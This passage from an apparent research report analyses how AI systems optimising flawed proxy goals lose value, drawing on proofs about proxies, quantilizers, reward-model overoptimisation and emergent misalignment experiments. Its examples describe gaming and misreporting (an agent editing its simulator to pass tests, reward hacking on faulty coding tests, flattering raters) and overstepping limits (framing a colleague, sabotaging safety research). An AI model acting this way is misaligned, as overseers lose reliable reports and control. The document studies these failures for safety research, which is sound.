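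*The reverse Goodhart problem* separates the same two kinds of failure. Maximising a proxy almost always achieves less than maximising the true goal would, which is close to a tautology. It is a further claim that true value will decline, and this isn't true of every proxy. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as how much worse the AI's outcome is than the best possible state, and actual proxy loss as how much worse it is than the starting state. With a start at 3 and 3, the ideal loss is 2.40 and the actual loss is 1.75. With a start at 2 and 2, the ideal loss is the same, but the actual loss is −0.25, a small gain. The value lost to misalignment depends on what people would have achieved with aligned AI, so neither figure quite measures it.

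Neth's balance conditions require only a ranking of states, so they are easier to accept but can't determine how large a loss is. Suppose that true value is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) instead of x + y. Neth uses this curve as an example of value with an upper and a lower limit. The ranking of states stays the same, and so does the AI's choice. But if a state with x and y both at 0 counts as worthless, the AI now keeps 97% of the best value, compared with 64% when value was x + y. So even a proof that an AI's goal is certain to make the world worse may establish only a tiny loss.

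All of these results concern where optimisation ends up, and Neth notes that they don't cover how quickly it gets there. This limitation matters less for long-run value than for most uses of the model, because an AI that steers civilisation for millions of years has plenty of time.

### Limiting the AI's impact and correcting its goal

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say it is unclear whether failures of this kind are easy to avoid. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies that work within their model.

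One remedy is to limit the AI's impact by requiring it to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. In the states it can still reach, a suitably chosen proxy equals true utility, so whatever raises one raises the other. But this constraint can also prevent any improvement. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves only 2 of the 100 units of resources for ad revenue and engagement quality. The best use of those 2 units is to keep each at its current value of 1, so utility stays at 16 when 20 was possible. It is also hard to tell an AI to leave a large set of attributes alone when nobody has a complete list of them.

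The other remedy is continued human input. People inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing, because the AI might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient AI, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for use elsewhere. If people always choose a proxy made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, then every sufficiently small step raises utility. The AI also has to work slowly enough for people to keep up.

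In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.5 for ad revenue at 1 and about 0.07 for diversity at 7. So the designers' proxy was the right one at first, but they should have stopped using it once all four attributes reached 5.

Combining the two remedies works better than using either alone. People let the AI trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one while holding everything else fixed, then choose a new pair. Ad revenue rises from 1 to 5 and diversity falls from 7 to 5, which uses the same resources but raises their sum from 8 to 10. A similar trade between engagement quality and well-being then brings utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best possible state in general, given some assumptions about the shapes of U and C.

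Neth objects that it asks for too much, because people would have to measure every attribute and how much each one matters in the current state. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He considers a more modest policy, "chill optimization", under which people use the best proxy available and stop if things start getting worse. They would need only a rough sense of whether life is improving, but the policy may not lead anywhere near the best state. Harm may appear late, or people may blame the AI for a decline that has another cause. Any policy of this kind also depends on an AI that lets people change its goal or switch it off.

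### When the goal includes everything but weighs it wrongly

Neth's other criticism is that a proxy can include every attribute people care about but give them the wrong weights. For example, if true value is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, people might use x + y. He points out that the original model directly covers only proxies that omit attributes, which he calls subset proxies.

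A proxy might also share no attributes with the true goal. People who care about x may optimise y because the two usually go together. If x and y compete for resources, the proof about floors still applies, and the AI drives x to its floor. This partly answers Carlsmith's question about when and why a correlation between two goals breaks down under optimisation. It breaks down when the AI has used up the easy gains and can get more of one only by taking resources from the other.

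Training can easily produce wrong weights. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI that divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of its work, only some of which the developers evaluate. In their example, human raters have trouble telling an uncomfortable correct answer from a pleasing wrong one, so the ratings give user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the AI learns to flatter. An aspect that the evaluation slightly overvalues can still lose effort to one that it greatly overvalues, so Wang and Huang's claim that overvalued aspects get too much effort doesn't always hold.

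Cross and colleagues worked out how bad wrong weights can be. Two of their models limit how often the AI's valuation may differ from the human one. A third assumes instead that the AI cares about every attribute people care about, so its proxy always rises when any attribute rises and the others stay fixed. In this model, the AI can be wrong only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

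Their result uses the idea of a Pareto-optimal state, in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another. Many very different states can meet this standard, because the definition doesn't depend on how much each attribute matters. For example, a state in which one attribute has all the resources and the rest have none can be Pareto-optimal.

Suppose that the attributes can take only a limited range of values and that human value rises with every one of them. Theorem 6.1 in the paper is then as follows. Some proxy that values every attribute is certain, under strong enough optimisation, to push true value down to a level η or below exactly when some Pareto-optimal state is worth η or less. (If that state is only a limit that the world can approach, the AI gets as close to it as it likes.)

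An AI that values every attribute will never settle for a state that it could improve in one respect without worsening any other, so it always ends up at a Pareto-optimal state and can't do worse than the worst of those. Cross and colleagues show how to construct, for any Pareto-optimal state, however lopsided, a proxy that rises with every attribute and is highest at exactly that state. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that values both would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

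A goal that includes everything people care about thus rules out pure waste and usually the very worst outcome, but it still allows a terrible compromise. True value could reach its minimum only if the worst possible state were itself Pareto-optimal, and Cross and colleagues consider the sets of possible states that allow this rather unnatural. They prove only that a harmful proxy exists, not how likely training is to produce one, and it may take very wrong weights to get close to the worst Pareto-optimal state.

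### An example with two attributes

An example invented for this report compares omitted attributes with wrong weights. Each state has two attributes, a and b, which can't go below zero, and a² + b² can be at most 1. The possible states fill a quarter of a disc, and the Pareto-optimal ones lie along its curved edge. A state with neither attribute is worth zero.

Suppose true value is 2a + b. The best state has a at about 0.89 and b at about 0.45, and is worth 2.24. An AI that swaps the weights and maximises a + 2b chooses a at about 0.45 and b at about 0.89, which is worth 1.79, or 80% of the best. An AI that ignores b chooses a = 1 and b = 0, which is worth 2, or 89% of the best. In this example, leaving out the less important attribute does less harm than swapping the weights.

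Now let true value be a × b, so that neither attribute is worth anything without the other. The best state has both at about 0.71 and is worth 0.5. Maximising a + 2b leads to the same state as before, which is now worth 0.4, again 80% of the best. But maximising a alone gives b = 0, so the value is zero.

The difference arises because a sum lets one attribute make up for a shortage of the other, and a product doesn't. The same pattern holds for larger errors in the weights. When true value is 2a + b, an AI that maximises a + 10b keeps 53% of the best value, and one that maximises a + 100b keeps 46%. Any AI that values both attributes keeps at least 45%, because the worst Pareto-optimal state, with a = 0 and b = 1, is worth that much. When true value is a × b, the same two AIs keep 20% and 2%. Theorem 6.1 doesn't strictly cover the product, because raising a adds nothing while b is zero, but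 sufficiently wrong weights can still bring the product arbitrarily close to zero.

Small errors in the AI's weights lose little value on the quarter-disc when true value is a weighted sum. The fraction of value that the AI keeps is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the AI's weights, drawn as arrows. The arrows for 2a + b and a + 2b are about 37° apart, so the AI keeps 80% of the value. An error of 10° would lose only 1.5%.

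That depends on the edge being curved. If the edge is instead a straight line, with a + b at most 1, an AI that maximises a weighted sum puts everything into whichever attribute it weighs more. With a true value of 2a + b, an AI that maximises a + 0.99b loses no value, while one that maximises a + 1.01b loses half. If a and b don't compete and can each reach 1 independently, an AI that values both will maximise both, whatever its weights.

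| Possible states | True value | Share kept by maximising a + 2b | Share kept by maximising a alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² ≤ 1 | 2a + b | 80% | 89% |
| a² + b² ≤ 1 | a × b | 80% | 0% |
| a + b ≤ 1 | 2a + b | 50% | 100% |
| a + b ≤ 1 | a × b | 0% | 0% |
| a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1 | 2a + b | 100% | 67% to 100% |
| a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1 | a × b | 100% | 0% to 100% |

The last two rows give ranges because an AI that ignores b has no reason to change b when the attributes don't compete.

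*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses similar geometry to analyse AI systems that learn from rewards. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, increasing the proxy also increases the true reward until the system reaches the boundary of what is possible. Whether the true reward then starts to fall also depends on the angle of that boundary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that stronger optimisation doesn't always make a proxy harmful, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

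The loss also shrinks if the AI cares partly about what its proxy leaves out. In Wang and Huang's model, λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the AI follows the evaluation rather than people's true goals. Suppose true value is a + b on the quarter-disc and the developers evaluate only a, with a weight of 1. When λ is 0.5, the AI in effect maximises a + 0.5b and achieves 95% of the best possible value. As λ approaches 1, that share falls to 71%.

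The size of the loss depends on which states are possible and on whether the things people value can substitute for each other. Yudkowsky's claim about boredom amounts to the view that nothing can substitute for variety, which makes total value more like a product of these things than a sum. Someone who thinks enough happiness could make up for sameness should expect much less loss from an AI that ignores variety.

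Technology will change which states are possible. At present, many of the things people value are hard to separate. For instance, it is difficult to make someone lastingly happy without friendship or some control over their own life. Wang and Huang note that such links reduce the loss, because an attribute that the AI ignores benefits from effort it spends on a related one. Suppose that on the quarter-disc b can't fall below half of a. An AI that maximises a alone then ends with a at 0.89 and b at 0.45, and achieves 80% of the best value of a × b. If it later finds a way to produce a without b, a × b falls to zero, although the AI's goal has not changed.

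## How accurate goals must be, and what limiting optimisation changes

Developers can't read an AI's goal directly as a list of attributes and weights, but they can compare its judgements with people's on many cases and count the disagreements. Cross and colleagues prove that even a very low count doesn't, in general, limit the damage.

### One wrong state

In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states. People and the AI each give every state a value from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that they disagree about at most a fraction β of the states. A value of 0 means the worst imaginable outcome, not extinction, so a state near 0 may be much worse than an empty universe.

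A proxy is catastrophic if fully optimising it drives true value to its minimum. If people consider no state perfect, and so value every state below 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever β is large enough to allow a single error. One such proxy matches the human value of every state except the worst, to which it assigns a value of 1. A strong enough optimiser of this proxy will bring about the worst state. Developers can rule this out only by making β so small that the AI's values must equal the human ones exactly.

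Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four settings but still crashes the trains. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 20 switches have just over a million. An AI that was wrong about just one would agree with people about 99.9999% of them and could still cause a crash.

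People are safer when they consider some states perfect, meaning they value them at 1. Because the AI's values are capped at 1, it can't rank the crash above a perfect state without undervaluing that state. With n perfect states, a proxy that is certain to be catastrophic needs at least n + 1 errors, provided people assign at least three different values. So people who would be fully satisfied with many different futures can tolerate a less accurate AI. This protection depends on the cap, since without it the AI could value the crash at 2.

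Under Jenner and Treutlein's bound, an AI that values every state to within ε loses at most 2ε. This is consistent with the above because the bound limits the size of the largest error, while β limits only the number of errors. The AI at the junction makes one error as large as the scale allows.

### A thin spike

The same problem arises when states vary continuously and small disagreements don't count. Another model by Cross and colleagues treats a state as a point in a box with any number of dimensions, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms. People and the AI each assign values to states, and these values have no sudden jumps and span the full range from 0 to 1. Testers draw states at random from a probability density of their choice. The AI passes if the probability that its value for a state differs from people's by more than α is below β.

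For any human values, and for any α and β above zero, some catastrophic proxy passes. The construction is roughly this.

1. Start with the human values and find a state b that people value at 0.
2. Add a thin spike at b, so that the AI values b at 1.
3. Adjust the AI's other values so that no other state ties with b.
4. Narrow the spike until the chance of a test landing on it is small enough.

If each random test has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on the spike, a thousand tests will all miss it 99.9% of the time. Deliberately checking b hardly helps, because the spike could be at a nearby state that is almost as bad.

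Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist. They call the spike not particularly natural and expect that, under a strong test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a prior, an assumption about how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Trained models tend towards simple functions, which seems to make a spike in exactly the wrong place less likely. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and with a suitable language, any particular goal can be made to look as likely or unlikely as one wants.

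A simple goal can also have a spike. For example, Jenner and Treutlein's sensor-hacking AI aims only to make the readings look good. It would accept any state with good readings, whereas the constructed proxy aims for the worst state. How bad the resulting state is depends on what else the AI does with the world.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund and colleagues try to prove a result about nearly all goals, which requires stronger assumptions. In their model, a designer gives a very capable agent some information about human preferences. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy, or way of behaving, that best serves the goal it has received. People assign each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and nearly all outcomes are worth about 0.

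They compare the agent's results with two reference points.

- The value of an uninformed policy is the best expected result of behaviour that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. A robot with a randomly initialised controller falls over and lies there. It achieves nothing but does no harm, so people keep roughly what they already had.
- The value of optimising an uninformed goal is the best expected result when a highly capable agent pursues a goal that contains no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random neural network might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. In the cases they have in mind, this value is close to 0 and far below that of the uninformed policy.

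The safety threshold lies between these two values, and Marklund and colleagues call any expected result below it catastrophic. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid with the goal of reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator to keep passing its tests. This risks a huge blackout. An agent acting at random could hardly get a code change accepted.

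Their main theorem gives the least information that a goal can contain if the agent is to reach the threshold T:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(T, u).

I is the number of bits of information the AI's goal contains about human preferences. The number u is the value of optimising an uninformed goal plus half the standard deviation of its results. D measures how hard it is to single out acceptable outcomes, and equals T·log₂(T/u) + (1 − T)·log₂((1 − T)/(1 − u)). The number p measures attainability. Each outcome has an average chance, across environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these averages.

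Dividing by p matters because a goal that names only one safe outcome isn't enough when that outcome will probably be impossible. The goal has to rank many alternatives correctly, since the agent must go through about 1/p of them before it finds one it can reach.

If T is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a billion, the goal needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is manageable. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent, meaning a full record of future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are only illustrative, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

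The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the goal in advance and that the goal scores outcomes rather than actions, so it doesn't cover an AI that imitates people or one that keeps learning what they want. It assumes that what people value is independent of what the agent can attain, and that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so nobody can infer how people feel about one disaster from how they feel about a similar one.

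This last condition is very unrealistic, and Marklund and colleagues relax it slightly. They group outcomes into clusters, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same value and there is no connection between clusters. A bound of the same form still holds, but p now refers to the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that the requirement barely shrinks if the outcomes within a cluster are equally attainable.

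But human preferences have patterns that connect very different outcomes. Someone who learns that people hate being deceived can predict how they would react to many deceptions nobody has tried yet. Grace's argument about learned faces relies on AI systems learning such patterns. The theorem assumes that most of these patterns don't exist, so it doesn't refute her argument.

### Means mistaken for ends

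There is reason to expect an AI to confuse means with ends, because people's choices reflect both. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy, and an AI watching could conclude that the person enjoys them. There is no particular reason to expect a spike at the worst possible state.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* contains an example with three states. An everyday state is worth 0 per step, a means state is worth −1 per step, and an end state is worth a large amount M. At each step in the everyday state, an agent that tries to leave has a small probability ε of reaching the means state. It can stay there for any number of steps or go straight to the end state, after which it returns to the everyday state.

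Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps per round and earns 100 − 1 = 99, an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the AI's goal gives the means a value of +1 instead of −1. The AI then earns 1 per step by its own goal if it stays at the means, but only 101/102, or 0.99, if it always moves on. So it stays there forever, and its true average is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

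True averages can only run from −1 to 0.97, so an error of 2 is larger than the whole range, even though it is small compared with an end worth 100. A bound like Jenner and Treutlein's still holds here, but it guarantees nothing useful.

A common way of learning goals from people can lead to this confusion. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they judge only what happens within each clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that if people also consider where a clip is heading, the method can learn the future value they expect from each state instead of the state's immediate value. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an AI that had learned its goal from people climbed a ladder it needed to use and stayed on the top rung.

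The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and its definition of confusion is probably too narrow for real systems. Slight confusion does so much damage in the example because the agent can't reach the end often but can stay at the means indefinitely. An AI that valued gathering resources partly for its own sake might keep gathering them and never use them. But if a settled galaxy can support good lives continuously, the end is as easy to repeat as the means, and a slight confusion should do much less damage.

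### Heavy-tailed errors

How much optimisation an imperfect goal can withstand depends partly on how often its errors are very large. The noisy measure described earlier remained useful even at extreme scores, where an option's expected true value was still half its score. Its errors were normally distributed, and normal distributions have light tails, so huge errors were extremely rare.

With heavy-tailed errors, the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so huge errors are uncommon but not extremely rare. If the error follows a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, instead of a normal one, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of only about 0.2, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of about 0.1. An extremely high score is almost always the result of a huge error, so it provides almost no information about true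 value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results and applies them to language model training. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, hoping to keep it where the learned reward is accurate. This penalty isn't enough when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a model could behave normally except for one response in 10,000 that scores a million by mistake. This would raise its average score by 100 while hardly changing its behaviour, so the penalty would stay small and the model would be no more useful than before.

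They don't claim that training will usually find such policies. With a fixed penalty rate, they think the reward and the distance from the starting model are more likely to grow together, which could allow real improvement. They expect the model will probably end up about as useful as it was at the start if developers cap the distance instead.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is encouraging, but they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Light tails also guarantee success only if the errors are independent of true value, and they doubt that this condition holds. In one of their counterexamples, the goal is exactly right about very good and very bad options but makes large, light-tailed errors about mediocre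 ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre options that the goal overrates, so strong selection achieves nothing.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on related results to describe three regimes. If true value has a heavier tail than the error, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Maier, Maier and David consider the harmful regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because its goals leave so much unconstrained, and say that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That gives developers a reason for caution, but nobody can estimate how likely the harmful regime is without knowing how the errors of such systems are distributed.

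### Optimising less

A goal that ruins the world under full optimisation may be useful under weaker optimisation. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and a number λ sets how strongly it optimises despite the penalty. The resulting rule has the same form as Cross and colleagues' rule for optimisation, with λ in place of k.

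Suppose there are a million equally likely states, one of which is a disaster that people value at 0 and the AI values at 1. People and the AI agree about the rest, valuing 1,000 of them at 0.9 and the others at 0.5. With no optimisation, expected human value is 0.50. It rises to 0.88 when the optimising power k is 30, then falls to 0.78 when k is 50 and 0.04 when k is 100. If the disaster were a thousand times rarer, expected human value would still fall to 0.04, but only when k reached about 170.

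Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can pass on, some goal, pursued at some level of optimisation, does better than every uninformed policy. The proof requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't identify the right level of optimisation or show that the gain is large. They also note that limiting what an AI can do limits the value it can produce.

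Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a more concrete proposal, the quantilizer, as an alternative to an AI that maximises its goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the proposal with the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether this causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a careful person might propose, and ranks the plans by how well they achieve its goal. As the forum post *when to use quantilization* defines it, a q-quantilizer then picks at random from the top fraction q.

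Suppose a careful planner is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans. The AI values 999 of them correctly, at 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. The other plan fakes the evidence of success, so the AI ranks it first, but its true value is −10.

| The AI picks at random from | Chance of the disastrous plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| The top 50% | 0.2% | 0.73 |
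| The top 10% | 1% | 0.84 |
| The top 1% | 10% | −0.10 |
| Only the top plan | 100% | −10 |

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of a base distribution of plans makes each plan at most ten times as likely as it was under that distribution. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times what sampling from the base distribution would cause, however wrong the AI's goal is. The forum post *explained simply quantilizers* adds that only quantilizers can offer this guarantee for every possible true goal. But the guarantee is of little use unless the base distribution is already safe. *quantilal control for finite mdps* states this assumption explicitly as a limit on the average hidden cost under the base distribution.

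The 10% quantilizer still loses about 0.16 compared with a fully aligned AI, which would choose the plan worth 0.999. Roughly 0.05 of that loss comes from picking at random among good plans, and the other 0.11 comes from the remaining chance of disaster.

In the long run the loss could be far larger, because the limit on how often a quantilizer chooses rare disastrous plans also applies to rare excellent ones. If the planner would propose a plan for the best feasible future once in a billion tries, the 10% quantilizer will choose it at most once in 100 million. On a linear view, it would lose almost all achievable value if all the familiar plans left most of space unused. It might still be much better than a maximiser with a bad enough goal, and no worse than people who would have followed the familiar plans themselves.

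The guarantee also weakens over many separate decisions. Some actions are harmful only in combination, and an AI that picks from the top 10% each time can make a sequence of six actions a million times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep the original guarantee, the AI would have to choose among whole long-term plans, and people would need a base distribution of safe plans for running a civilisation.

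### From possible losses to expected ones

"Catastrophe" means something different in each of these models, and so does the range of cases in which it happens.

| Work | What counts as catastrophe | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross and colleagues | True value falls to its minimum | For some goal that passes the test |
| Marklund and colleagues | Expected value falls below a threshold no higher than the value of an uninformed policy | For every goal with too little information, if their conditions hold |
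| Kwa and colleagues | The AI is no more useful than the model it started as | For some policies, if errors have heavy tails |

Estimating expected loss requires the probability of each kind of error as well as the loss it would cause. Suppose a human-run future with aligned AI would be worth 0.20, a catastrophic goal reduces this to 0, and an ordinary flawed goal reduces it to 0.19. If 1% of the goals that pass a test are catastrophic, the expected loss is about 0.012. If half are, it is 0.105. The existence proofs of Cross and colleagues are compatible with both figures, and with much smaller ones. They refute the claim that high agreement on random cases guarantees a small loss, but they don't support a prediction that the loss will be large.

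Marklund and colleagues come closer to a prediction, because their theorem averages over the preferences people might have and the environments the AI might face. If human values were as patternless as they assume, giving a very capable AI a fixed goal with too little information would normally lead to an expected result below their threshold. The more patterns human values have and the better training captures them, the weaker that conclusion becomes.

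Where developers test an AI matters at least as much as how often it passes. Suppose they could draw test cases from the states that the AI would actually bring about at full power. If its valuations differed from people's by more than 0.01 in fewer than 1% of those cases, the expected human value of the outcome would be at most 0.02 below the AI's own estimate. The test would catch even a small set of states that the AI greatly overvalued, because a strong optimiser would steer towards those states and they would appear among the test cases. But people would have to judge the states correctly without being fooled, and for the distant future they would have only predictions to judge, perhaps supplied by the AI itself.

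## What experiments on trained models show

How much value a flawed goal loses depends on which errors training produces, and proofs alone can't settle that. Experiments on trained language models give some evidence, but they examine chat answers, computer code and stated preferences, so none measures the value of a long-run future. Several do test assumptions behind estimates of the loss, such as whether stronger optimisation makes a flawed goal worse and whether errors in one area spread to others.

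### Reward models under optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

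They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start, and wrote d for its square root. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score R rose, peaked and fell, along curves that fit these formulas:

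best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting model has a gold score of 0. Roughly, α describes how fast the score improves at first, and β how strongly the improvement later reverses.

In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance. Doubling the distance takes a much larger n, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the score peaked when the proxy was used to pick the best of 150 answers, the formula would put it back at 0 only at the best of about 26 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended n to 60,000. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the score returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

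Larger proxies and more data made the decline in the gold score milder, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart causes most of the decline. If the proxies' only errors had been independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would have kept rising.

This is good evidence for one step in the fragility argument, that a proxy can work well under weak optimisation and badly under strong optimisation. It is much weaker evidence about how bad the result eventually gets. Both formulas fall without limit as d grows, but nobody tested them at extreme values of d, and a score of 0 only means the answers are no better than the starting model's. The experiment also leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people really want.

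It is less clear that a more capable optimiser does more damage. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. They had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. But they tested only two sizes, and they warn that the pattern may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

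### What later work changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods still over-optimise, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Long answers are a common symptom of over-optimisation, but discouraging them didn't remove the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

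Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. Informally, the largest possible gain over the starting model is about

σ√(2 × min{K, log(pM)}).

Here K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation may not help and could do harm. More data therefore lets developers safely optimise only a little harder. Doubling the possible gain requires quadrupling log(pM), for example by going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a trillion.

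In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

The derivation treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, much as Marklund and colleagues' theorem treats outcomes. The rule still fits real reward models, even though they can learn patterns. This fit doesn't show that human preferences lack patterns, because p partly reflects how well preferences about one request carry over to another. It does suggest that adding more data of the same kind is a slow way to make strong optimisation safe, at least for judging answers to everyday requests.

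### How far a narrow flaw spreads

In the mathematical models of omitted and misweighed attributes, an AI can be wrong about variety and right about everything else. In language models, errors may occur together. Jan Betley and co-workers discovered this in 2025, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

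Narrow training on subjects other than code can also make a model misaligned outside those subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models with narrow misaligned training in medicine, finance or sport each answered 168 questions from outside their subject, eight times per question. The misaligned share of their answers was 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. The effect varies between questions, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model's internal activity before the narrow training predicts which questions it will later answer badly.

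If errors spread like this, an estimate of lost value that counts only the flaw developers know about will be too low. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for treating the effect as ordinary generalisation from training data. On that view, good behaviour should spread too, so a model with mostly good training might behave well even in areas that nobody thought to cover.

The value lost at a misalignment rate of 27% depends on how the effects of an AI's choices combine. Suppose that each choice independently has a 27% chance of being worthless. If the value of the choices simply adds up, the AI keeps 73% of what was possible on average. If a single bad choice ruins everything, it has about a 0.2% chance of getting through 20 choices. These experiments don't help to decide which case is closer to running a civilisation.

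Dubiński and colleagues also tested several ways to prevent the problem, including diluting the bad examples with ordinary helpful ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on various mixtures, then asked the models open-ended questions both with and without an instruction to format the answer like the code in the training data.

| Model | Misaligned answers, usual form (any mixture up to 90% insecure code) | Code-like form, 20% insecure code | Code-like form, 90% insecure code |
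|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the bad training also left some of the misalignment.

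These results are relevant to whether a low error rate in testing means a small loss. Cross and colleagues proved that a goal can pass a test and still be catastrophic, but their example was an artificial spike at the worst state. In these experiments, ordinary training produced models that made almost no errors on the usual questions but many in one region. That region is much easier to find than a spike because it resembles the training data, so someone who knows what that data contained can guess where to look. Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial. They still think the repairs may be worth using, because the repairs often reduce misalignment even in that region, though some remains.

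### Learned reward hacking

In those experiments, researchers supplied the bad examples, but a flawed reward can also teach bad behaviour without anyone demonstrating it. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, for example by passing a coding test without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

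Jose and Stastny (2026) independently repeated the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, and rewarded it for passing the tests. They also measured its behaviour in other situations, including whether it would frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to do so.

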